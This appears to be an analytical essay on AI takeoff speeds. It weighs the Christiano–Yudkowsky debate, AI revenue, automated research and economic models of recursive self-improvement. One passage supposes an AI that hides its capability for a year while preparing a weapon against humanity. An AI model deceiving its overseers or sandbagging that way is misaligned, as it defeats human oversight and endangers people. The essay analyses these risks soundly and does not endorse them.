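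The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the main reason to think Lambert underrates automated researchers. As Noahpinion quotes him, Patel argues that AI has overtaken the best people wherever it can practise thousands of times and check its answers, as in programming contests, and that much of AI research is like this. The preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts on research taste also support his argument. Lambert would reply that those tests score one thing at a time. Patel's answer to the problem of 300 tasks a day is that full automation would replace the overloaded human manager too. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same difficulty, but he offers no evidence, and there may be none until AI manages large projects.

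### Measuring the loop

Lambert relies mostly on experience, while the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). OpenAI reported in September that its models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time on its own research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Anthropic reported that its models led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of its research tasks, but did none of them entirely alone. Naam reasons that fully automated research would require completing many tasks in sequence, some of them weeks or months long, and that AI isn't close to doing this.

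By November, Naam thought the evidence had become stronger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that the models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests of software tasks give figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. The OpenAI figure also depends on Naam's adjustment for vague or impossible tasks.

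Naam's second piece of evidence is that a large increase in AI use has brought a much smaller increase in research. OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. If that pattern continued, doubling the number of experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens. The comparison is rough, because researchers use tokens for other things, the supply of chips limits how many experiments they can run, and the experiments may have improved.

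According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. They find that AI progress has accelerated but each step costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* recounts that some sceptics also responded to METR's report on Anthropic by observing that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

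These figures all describe AI that works under human direction, while Eth and Davidson's argument is about millions of AI researchers that need no direction. Naam addresses that case in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). Eth and Davidson assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Naam thinks the best experiments with large teams of agents show much smaller gains on hard problems, with each doubling of the team adding at most the same fixed amount.

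The pace of progress depends heavily on how research output grows with the number of agents. Suppose a million agents, about twenty doublings from one, produce 20 units of output. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many agents, but the next doubling of efficiency takes 10 per cent more research. After twenty doublings of efficiency, the research needed for the next one has risen nearly sevenfold. If output is proportional to the number of agents, it has risen about a millionfold, and the next doubling takes far less time than the first. If each doubling of the number of agents adds only one unit, output has risen from 20 to 40, and the next doubling takes more than three times as long as the first.

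Naam's experiments may understate what agents can do together, because companies have only recently begun to train them for it. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with shared goals and tools for sending messages. In September, OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Naam replies that someone still has to measure what the extra agents contributed. He admits that there is less evidence than he would like and says he will revise his view as more appears. His argument is also a better answer to Eth and Davidson than to Yudkowsky, who never expected much from large numbers of minds and cared far more about the quality of each one.

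Another reason to doubt a runaway loop is the time each round takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that capability can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. This couldn't happen if training a new system always took at least a month. A minimum training time would rule out only the most extreme explosions, however, because the paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite by any fixed date.

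Lambert and Naam predict that progress before full automation will be quick but will depend on ever more computing power. They also predict that AI will manage long research projects later than most forecasts imply. Eth and Davidson could accept all of that and expect full automation a few years later, so the real test of the two views comes after full automation. Naam expects AI eventually to do all of its own research, but doubts that this would set off an intelligence explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

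A feedback loop that weakens over time can still produce a year of very rapid growth. In Eth and Davidson's example, growth is thirtyfold, but the loop is only slightly too weak to sustain itself. Naam thinks the real loop is five to ten times too weak, so he would expect it to fade much sooner if the stock of chips were fixed.

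## Why the record so far barely separates the two views

An observation helps decide between two views only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability under one view divided by the probability under the other.

If you think the gradual and fast views are equally likely, an event that had a 90 per cent chance under the gradual view and a 60 per cent chance under the fast view should raise your confidence in the gradual view from 50 to 60 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, which moves your odds on the gradual view from even to 1.5 to 1. If the event had a 90 per cent chance under both views, the ratio would be 1 and your confidence should stay at 50 per cent. Such an event supports neither view over the other, though it is easy to count it as a success for the one you prefer because it was likely under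 that view.

Likelihood ratios from unrelated observations multiply, so four observations that each favor the gradual view by a ratio of 1.5 would raise its odds relative to the fast view about fivefold. If all four result from the same underlying fact, they should count only once.

### What each side expected to see by now

As of late 2026, AI's measured abilities have risen fairly smoothly, AI companies earn a great deal of money, AI writes much of the code in AI laboratories, and outsiders have seen no runaway acceleration.

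Almost everyone in the dispute expected smooth gains at this stage. Christiano expects them throughout, and Eth and Davidson's argument doesn't depend on a jump. Yudkowsky expects a jump, but only at a threshold that AI hasn't reached. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says "these worlds look the same until you are dead", since it describes Christiano as expecting steady growth and Yudkowsky as expecting steady growth until everyone suddenly dies.

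Smooth gains may still count slightly against Yudkowsky, because he thought AI had already made some jumps. One of his examples was AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go far better than earlier programs. Christiano answered that too few people had been working on such problems to fill in the gaps, and that he would expect far fewer AlphaGos if trillions of dollars went into AI. Spending has since grown enormously and progress has stayed fairly smooth. If Christiano had been 95 per cent sure of this and somebody on Yudkowsky's side 80 per cent sure, the ratio would be about 1.2. (Neither man gave such numbers.)

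How smooth progress looks also depends on what you measure. In comments on the debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in Penn Treebank perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Gwern replied that nobody could have told from the trend at which score a model would become useful. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rate of improvement never changes, but in the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society.

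Christiano and proponents of the steep fast view both expect AI to help with research long before it can do all of it, so the automation of coding doesn't separate their views. Large investment doesn't either. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that in Davidson's model, exciting demonstrations attract money well before takeoff.

Yudkowsky's position is more vulnerable to present evidence. When Christiano argued that AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI great at it, Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month or even an hour. Scott Alexander objected that this requires a strange path, in which some systems help researchers a little, much better systems help no more, and then superintelligence arrives. OpenAI's Codex, which writes code, was already helping programmers a little at the time.

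Coding tools have since become steadily more useful. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on CSET's July 2025 workshop, found that each new generation of models takes on research tasks that used to need people. If a believer in the gap had given this progress a 50 per cent chance and Christiano had given it 90, the likelihood ratio would be 1.8 in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky could answer that none of these tools improves itself in the sense he meant, which would bring the ratio closer to 1.

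The absence of a runaway so far is only weak evidence against the steep view. On that view, a runaway can't begin until AI does all of its own research, so nobody who holds it expected one yet. Christiano has said that in 2010 he gave about a 5 per cent chance to AI transforming the world by 2023, and that he wasn't sure Yudkowsky's expected dates were very different from his. If someone who held the steep view had given a runaway a 3 per cent chance in each year from 2013, the probability of thirteen years without one would have been 67 per cent. Its absence would then favour the gradual view by a factor of at most 1.5. At 1 per cent a year, the factor would be at most about 1.1.

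### What AI companies' revenue shows

Christiano has made the most careful attempt to find evidence in the period before takeoff. He notes that most people in the debate expect explosive growth eventually, so they can disagree about how much AI will earn before then. He expects general AI systems to bring in tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. People who expect a fast takeoff should expect less, but he didn't know how much less. His guesses ranged from $10 million, which ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion.

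He then spread the fast view's probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. The range from $10 million to $10 trillion covers six tenfold increases, so under the fast view takeoff has a one-in-six chance of beginning in each.

When revenue reaches $1 billion, it has passed through two of the six tenfold increases. On the fast view, there was a two-thirds chance that takeoff wouldn't have begun by then. On the gradual view, it was practically certain that revenue would get this far first. The likelihood ratio in favor of the gradual view is 1 divided by 2/3, or 3/2. At $100 billion, revenue has passed through four of the six, the chance of no takeoff by then on the fast view is one-third, and the ratio is 3.

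When Christiano made this calculation, he guessed that general AI systems would earn around $1 billion in 2023 and were on track for $10 billion two or three years later. Revenue has grown much faster than that. Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly above $65 billion at the end of July (Reuters, August 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*), and unnamed sources put OpenAI's near $70 billion (Axios, September 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Neither figure is audited, and both scale up recent sales to a full year, which overstates what a fast-growing company has earned in the past twelve months.

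Taken at face value, the figures add up to about $135 billion, without counting Google or anyone else, and the ratio is 3.2. Because the scale is logarithmic, accounting errors have little effect on the ratio, which would still be 2.8 if the true total were half as large.

The range matters much more, and people who expect a fast takeoff need not accept Christiano's. One critic pointed out that language translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry and that computers had been doing the cheap end of it since the 1990s. The critic argued that no sensible person would have expected ordinary AI to stay below $1 billion. Christiano was willing to raise the upper end to $100 trillion. The table shows the ratio in favour of the gradual view for several ranges, each spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

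| Revenue range in which takeoff begins, on the fast view | Ratio at $1 billion | Ratio at $100 billion | Ratio at $135 billion | Ratio at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3 | 3.2 | 6 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 4 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The evidence so far does not count against the position in the last row. Christiano challenges anyone who holds it to explain why ordinary AI could earn $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion. Without a reason, the narrow range looks like a way of avoiding the evidence.

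Multiplying these ratios by the one for the absence of a runaway would count the same evidence twice. Both rest on the fact that takeoff hasn't happened, which one calculation measures against revenue and the other against calendar time.

Christiano's prediction could also still fail. AI revenue of $135 billion is only about a tenth of one per cent of world output. Even if it tripled every year, it would take about four years to reach $10 trillion. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, as Kokotajlo expects, it would come long before AI revenue reached the level that Christiano's gradual view requires.

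### Whether today's AI is the right kind to judge by

Many people who expect a fast takeoff reject attempts to test their view against the record so far. They say the debate was always about AI far more capable than today's, and that the sudden part would start only once AI was good enough at AI research to keep improving itself. If so, revenue from chatbots and coding assistants doesn't test their view. One critic of Christiano's calculation compared the fast view to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Measuring that half-life gives a physicist no reason to doubt the law, and the critic argued that Christiano was likewise wrong to invent a prediction for the fast view.

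Others make the same point by distinguishing a weak kind of thinking from a strong kind that can grow into general intelligence. AI companies might sell an enormous amount of the weak kind without providing any evidence about when the strong kind will appear or what will happen when it does.

Christiano answers that any claim about takeoff speed requires an opinion about weaker AI. If weaker AI transforms the world first, the takeoff was slow in the sense he cares about, whatever arrives afterwards. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is therefore predicting that weaker AI won't transform the world first, and must have some idea of how far it will get. He complained that the fast view, as far as he could tell, allowed almost anything until right at the end.

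He is right that a view gains no support from surviving if it rules nothing out. If Yudkowsky's threshold is compatible with every possible record up to the final month before takeoff, no record before that month can support it, while Christiano's view gains a little support whenever one of his riskier predictions comes true. He illustrates this with one person who thinks the world will end on a fixed date and another who thinks it will end at a random moment before then. Each quiet day makes the second person's view a little less likely.

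But the critics are right that the gain may be small. Someone who always expected ordinary AI to become a trillion-dollar business before the threshold has no reason to change their view. Christiano thinks such people should at least keep count of the evidence against them. A person who is 99.9 per cent sure of something can disregard a single likelihood ratio of 2 against it, but ten of them reduce that confidence to about 50 per cent.

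Yudkowsky gave reasons why AI might have little economic effect before it causes a catastrophe, including regulation. He has said, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because governments can delay the car but not the catastrophe. AI revenue has grown very quickly despite regulators, which may count somewhat against his view, though most of that growth has been in products such as coding assistants that need no licence.

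His other reason was deception. Suppose an AI has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months and needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to wait a year while pretending to be less capable than it is. A year without an attack would then look the same whether the danger was real or not, so it couldn't be evidence for either side.

### The one bet they could find

Yudkowsky and Christiano knew that their disagreement produced few testable predictions, and they spent some time looking for one. Christiano offered to bet on economic growth. He gave a more than 25 per cent chance that automation would drive four consecutive years of global growth above 10 per cent before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, when the winnings would be of little use to him.

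Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. According to Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave AI an 8 per cent chance of being able to win a gold medal there by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it 16 per cent. Success would therefore favour Yudkowsky by a ratio of 2, while failure would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and Christiano accepted that he had lost.

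This is the only result that the two agreed in advance to count, and it favours the fast side, but it should count for little. Christiano wrote that neither man had thought hard about the question and that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. The bet also tested how soon AI would become good at mathematics, not how suddenly. A gradualist who was more impressed by AI than Christiano and gave a gold medal a 30 per cent chance would have made a more accurate forecast than either man.

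The result wasn't a jump either. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that Google's Deep Think system had already solved a "medium-hard" problem from an American competition in May, and that older models had come close. The most natural reading is that Yudkowsky made the better forecast of one capability, and this is a reason to trust his other AI forecasts slightly more.

Christiano also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could make the surprising prediction. They found no clean disagreement that would be settled before what Christiano called "the end of days".

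### Why new evidence may not settle it

CSET's workshop ran into the same problem with a larger group, drawn from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong opinions tended to fall into two clusters. One expected rapid progress leading to superintelligence, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still short of people in some important areas. The second cluster is closer to Lambert than to Christiano, who expects no such plateau.

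Toner and colleagues report as a key finding that it will be hard to use evidence to decide between the two views in advance. Both views rely on assumptions that let their supporters explain why things will later return to the course they expected, whatever happens now.

The first example is using a computer with a mouse and keyboard, which AI systems did badly when the workshop met. Someone who expects slow progress takes this as a sign that AI lacks general intelligence, since almost any office worker can use a computer. Someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the screen, and predicts that performance will catch up quickly once that software improves.

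The other example runs the opposite way, because here AI can do a growing share of research tasks. Somebody who expects fast progress argues that each newly automated task speeds up the automation of the rest. Somebody who expects slow progress replies that the automated tasks are the ones that are easy to describe and check. If so, fast progress on them only means reaching the harder tasks sooner. While progress continues, it is hard to know whether it will stall later.

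The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with all three of the workshop's models of automation, which is why the AI Futures Project and the sceptics could draw opposite conclusions from it. In an "explosion", AI raises research output by perhaps 20 per cent at first, and later multiplies it by ten, a hundred and a thousand. In a "fizzle", AI automates more and more of the work, but the results are too small to keep the acceleration going. In the third model, people still have to do some tasks that AI can't, which limits the gain. If AI did half the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast.

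Toner and colleagues may be slightly too pessimistic, because explaining evidence away usually implies a prediction that could turn out wrong. If AI struggles to use a mouse only because of poor software, then better software should produce rapid improvement. If it hasn't after a few years, that explanation will be much less believable. Similarly, anyone who says that AI can do only easily specified tasks should be able to name a task that it won't manage soon. These explanations become testable once people commit to such predictions in advance, which few have done. Toner and colleagues themselves recommend collecting better indicators of progress.

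### How far to update

The record so far gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 between Christiano's gradual view and the steep fast view. Under both views, smooth gains, growing revenue, partly automated coding and the absence of a runaway were close to certain at this stage. On this evidence, someone who was undecided between them in 2023 should still be undecided.

The record counts modestly against a sudden threshold. Multiplying the ratios of 1.2 for smooth gains, 1.8 for coding tools and up to 3.2 for revenue would exaggerate the case, because the same improving models produce all three. The lost bet, though, slightly favours the threshold view. A combined ratio of about 2 seems fair, with anything from 1 to 3 defensible, depending on how much someone expected from ordinary AI beforehand. At a ratio of 2, someone who gave the two views equal odds should now give the threshold about one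 chance in three, and someone who was 90 per cent sure of a threshold should still be about 82 per cent sure.

Over the same years, people have learned much more about when powerful AI might arrive than about how fast takeoff would be. Christiano has said that the progress of language models moved him from a 25 to a 50 per cent chance that scaling up today's methods would soon transform the world, which tripled the odds. By his economic definition, an earlier arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely, because it leaves weaker AI less time to double the world's output first.

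## Whether AI research would speed itself up without more inputs

Christiano and the proponents of a steep takeoff differ mostly over whether better software could keep AI progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Good assumed something like this, because a machine that could design better machines seemed certain to set off an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that an explosion doesn't necessarily follow. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, progress could slow down even if AI did all of its own research.

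In the paper, nine economists look for the conditions under which AI progress would keep speeding up while the number of people, the stock of chips and all other outside inputs stayed the same. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stronger case in which capability becomes infinite by a fixed date.

### Deriving the condition

They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. Applied to AI, it is:

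new efficiency per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more people work at once, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of efficiency = L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is positive and the number of researchers stays fixed, growth slows as efficiency rises. With a β of 0.5, the growth rate halves when efficiency quadruples. Industries from farming to semiconductors have followed this pattern, so they have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at a steady rate.

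The elasticity of new efficiency with respect to existing efficiency is 1 − β, meaning that 1 per cent more efficiency changes the yearly output of new efficiency by (1 − β) per cent. AI adds to this because better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. Suppose that 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by c per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability raises research effort by e per cent. Then:

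total elasticity = (1 − β) + λ × e × c

What happens next depends on whether this total is below, at or above 1. Suppose efficiency has quadrupled while all outside inputs stayed fixed:

- At a total of 0.5, efficiency now grows half as fast as before, and progress fizzles out.
- At exactly 1, it grows at the same rate as before, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- At 1.5, it grows twice as fast, and the acceleration sustains itself.

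A total of exactly 1 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But Eth and Davidson point out in their Forethought paper that people might keep the total near 1 by tightening rules when AI seemed to be moving too fast and relaxing them when it slowed, much as governments did with restrictions during the pandemic.

The total exceeds 1 when λ × e × c is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives a form that is easier to measure:

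(λ/β) × e × c > 1

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the long-run percentage gain in efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort. Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but their ratio can be calculated from growth rates. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, rising effort speeds up growth exactly as much as harder ideas slow it down, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The return to research is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Multiplying it by e and c gives the strength of the feedback loop.

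### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They chose that rate for research effort because staff numbers at the leading companies and the stock of AI chips have both grown about that fast. These assumptions imply a return to research of 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that better algorithms and more training compute raise capability equally, because both raise effective compute. The historical relationship between compute and ECI scores then gives a c of about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

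With a return of 1 and a c of 6.5, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. At that rate, the 4.5 points from doubling efficiency roughly double research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take the same time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

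The best available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a roughly fourfold productivity uplift. Spread over the 16 points, this uplift is about 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop strength of just under 0.6. If outside inputs stopped growing and progress were proportional to effort, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35 per cent longer than the last.

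In a METR research note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they are least sure how much extra capability speeds up algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The lowest are for pretraining alone, the long first phase of training a model, and the highest is for the whole process of building one. Anything below threefold would make the loop weaker than in their calibration. The table shows what their formula gives for threefold progress and for the two whole-process estimates, 3.5-fold and tenfold, with the growth of research effort unchanged. These calculations are not in their paper.

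| Algorithmic progress per year | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Uplift needed over 16 points | Loop strength if uplift is 4 | Loop strength if uplift is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 12 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 9 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 3.2 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

If progress is tenfold, the conclusion reverses, because 9 per cent per point is then more than enough. If the uplift is 2, it reverses again, because that is only about 4 per cent per point, which is too little.

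Changing one input at a time can also mislead. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Suppose running AI accounts for a tenth of research spending and grew a hundredfold over a year while every other input tripled. Research effort would then have grown more than fourfold. Even with tenfold algorithmic progress, the threshold would be about 10 per cent, and the reported uplift would fall just short of it.

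### Why Naam gets a much weaker loop

Naam estimated in September that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 today, where 1 is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong. If AI's contribution to research doubled, and the loop's strength with it, the loop would sustain itself by their figures but remain well below the threshold by Naam's.

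The uplift figure comes from staff estimates of how much AI helps them with their own work, but research also needs chips for experiments, which may partly explain the gap. Cunningham and colleagues think an uplift of 4 is very likely an overestimate, and that research output rises by less than the uplift because labour is only one of the inputs. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' pay. If labour counts for a third of research effort, an uplift of 4 raises total effort by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per ECI point, which gives a loop strength of 0.19. An uplift of 2 gives 0.09. These strengths would have to rise about fivefold and elevenfold respectively, which is close to Naam's range, though this doesn't show that he reasoned the same way. He says he could be wrong, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

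Another way to estimate e avoids surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures suggesting that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, e is that percentage multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI. For e to reach 15 per cent per point, running AI would have to take between half and all of the research budget, or between a quarter and a half with tenfold algorithmic progress. Nobody has published the actual share, and the estimates of a point's worth are old and combine two studies.

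The ECI may not be the right measure of capability for this purpose. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Benjamin Todd, compares it with an index that Anthropic compiles from its own tests. Anthropic's Mythos model looked like about six months of progress in two months on that index, while outsiders estimated that it was on trend on the ECI. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, which he thinks matter more for starting a feedback loop. Using Anthropic's index would change both c and the number of points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it isn't clear which way the result would move.

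### How large the return to research has been

Eth and Davidson focus on the return to research because they consider AI that has already automated all research. In their model, software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, so e × c equals 1 and the return alone decides the outcome. Cunningham and colleagues' figures put e × c at a little under 0.6 today. Both papers could therefore be right, because the loop could be too weak now and become strong enough at full automation.

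Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. It needs two papers to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two copies. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in this example becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so Garicano and Imas's conclusion that this is probably happening in AI can't show whether research would speed itself up without an estimate of how much harder they are getting to find.

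To estimate the return from past data, researchers compare the growth of efficiency in a field with the growth in the number of people working on it. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by Epoch AI, which put the return in computer vision at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other areas were:

- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation
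- 1.6 for how efficiently AI learns from trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems

Eth and Davidson also compared the median improvement in algorithms across computer science, 28 per cent a year, with growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. That gives a return of about 4, though they advise particular caution about this estimate. Davidson had earlier estimated a return of about 7 for computer hardware, so a return well above 1 isn't absurd.

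Their final estimate depends heavily on judgement. They thought the true return could be up to twice as high because the studies leave out improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps twice as high again because AI has gained new abilities as well as becoming cheaper. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, which has a geometric midpoint of 1, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments and researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not.

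Headcount is also a crude measure of research effort. If a field attracts less able people as it grows, headcount overstates the growth in effort, and the true return is higher than the estimate. If researchers get better tools, headcount understates that growth, and the true return is lower than the estimate. Headcount also leaves out the extra chips researchers used, which may account for much of past progress.

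Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, raises a more basic objection to the method in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that a return above 1 in the past wouldn't guarantee an explosion. A company that doubles its staff and machines can at least double its output by doing everything twice, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and then combine the results. The usual models assume that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others.

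He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time. Better coordination tools can raise this ceiling. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result still holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

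Past data can't tell us which case applies if, as Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Naam's evidence that large teams of agents gain little from each doubling suggests the ceiling on how many can work together could be low today. But automated researchers can share code and results instantly and don't need years of training, so Trammell expects automation to raise that ceiling in a large one-time jump. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he objects mainly to confident forecasts of when.

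### When better AI also buys more chips

The supply of chips won't stay fixed. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and those make the next AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the software loop, and that progress accelerates if their combined strength exceeds 1. A software loop of 0.56 would need more than 0.44 from the economic loops. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

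Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study the combined effect in a model where progress in one industry also makes research in others more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't change that result if task automation advances fast enough. In their summary for World Commerce Review, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they write that an intelligence explosion "has become a question of parameters".

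An explosion that takes years to arrive wouldn't fit either camp's view neatly. It would be much slower than the takeoff of months that proponents of the steep view fear, but people who think AI progress will level off don't expect an explosion at all.

### Why a self-amplifying loop can look ordinary

You might hope to spot a self-sustaining loop by watching whether AI improves unusually fast. Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why this could fail. He models the loop with a reproduction number, which works much like k in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile:

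R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and training and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI if the whole expression is above 1, and its effects die away if it is below 1. This is essentially Cunningham and colleagues' condition, except that Burtsev adds a delay between generations.

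The overall pace of research doesn't appear in the formula for R. In Burtsev's simplest model, a company that doubles its spending may progress faster, but the feedback and the drag increase in equal proportion, so R stays the same. Fast growth is therefore not sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

In this model, a small improvement can grow by a factor of at most R in each generation, however much a company spends. If R is 1.1 and a generation takes six months, the improvement grows by at most 21 per cent a year and takes more than three and a half years to double. That growth would be very hard to notice in a field where algorithmic efficiency already triples every year. If R is 2, the improvement could double every six months.

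The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence about the loop. Noahpinion quotes a passage in which METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. More chips for experiments or a one-time gain from adopting coding agents could still explain it. Even an acceleration caused entirely by AI could come from a loop with an R below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R never reaches 1, yet feedback brings superintelligence forward from 96 years away to 74. He chose his scenarios' numbers to show how the model behaves, not as forecasts.

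Measuring a single company could also miss a feedback loop that runs through several. Suppose three laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own and gain another 0.2 from each of the other two by copying their methods. None could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined R is 1.1.

### Why a value measured now doesn't fix later ones

Even a perfect measurement today would show only the loop's current strength. The figure of 9 per cent per ECI point is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They observe that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first 8 points and from 1.5 to 4 over the next 8, the overall average would still be 9 per cent, but the average over the last 8 points would be 13 per cent. On their other assumptions,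 the loop strength would have risen from about 0.3 to 0.8.

Bottlenecks would also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. If training a model consisted of two processes that cost the same, and AI could improve only one of them, making that process ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making it a hundred times as efficient would raise the overall gain to just under 2, and no further improvement to that process could take it past 2. The loop might look self-sustaining for a while, but it would then stall unless AI learned to improve the other process as well.

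A spurt could also be limited to the skills that AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, than for AI's abilities in general. Researchers might then measure the feedback loop in algorithms correctly, and people could still draw the wrong conclusions from it about what AI could do in a hospital or a law firm.

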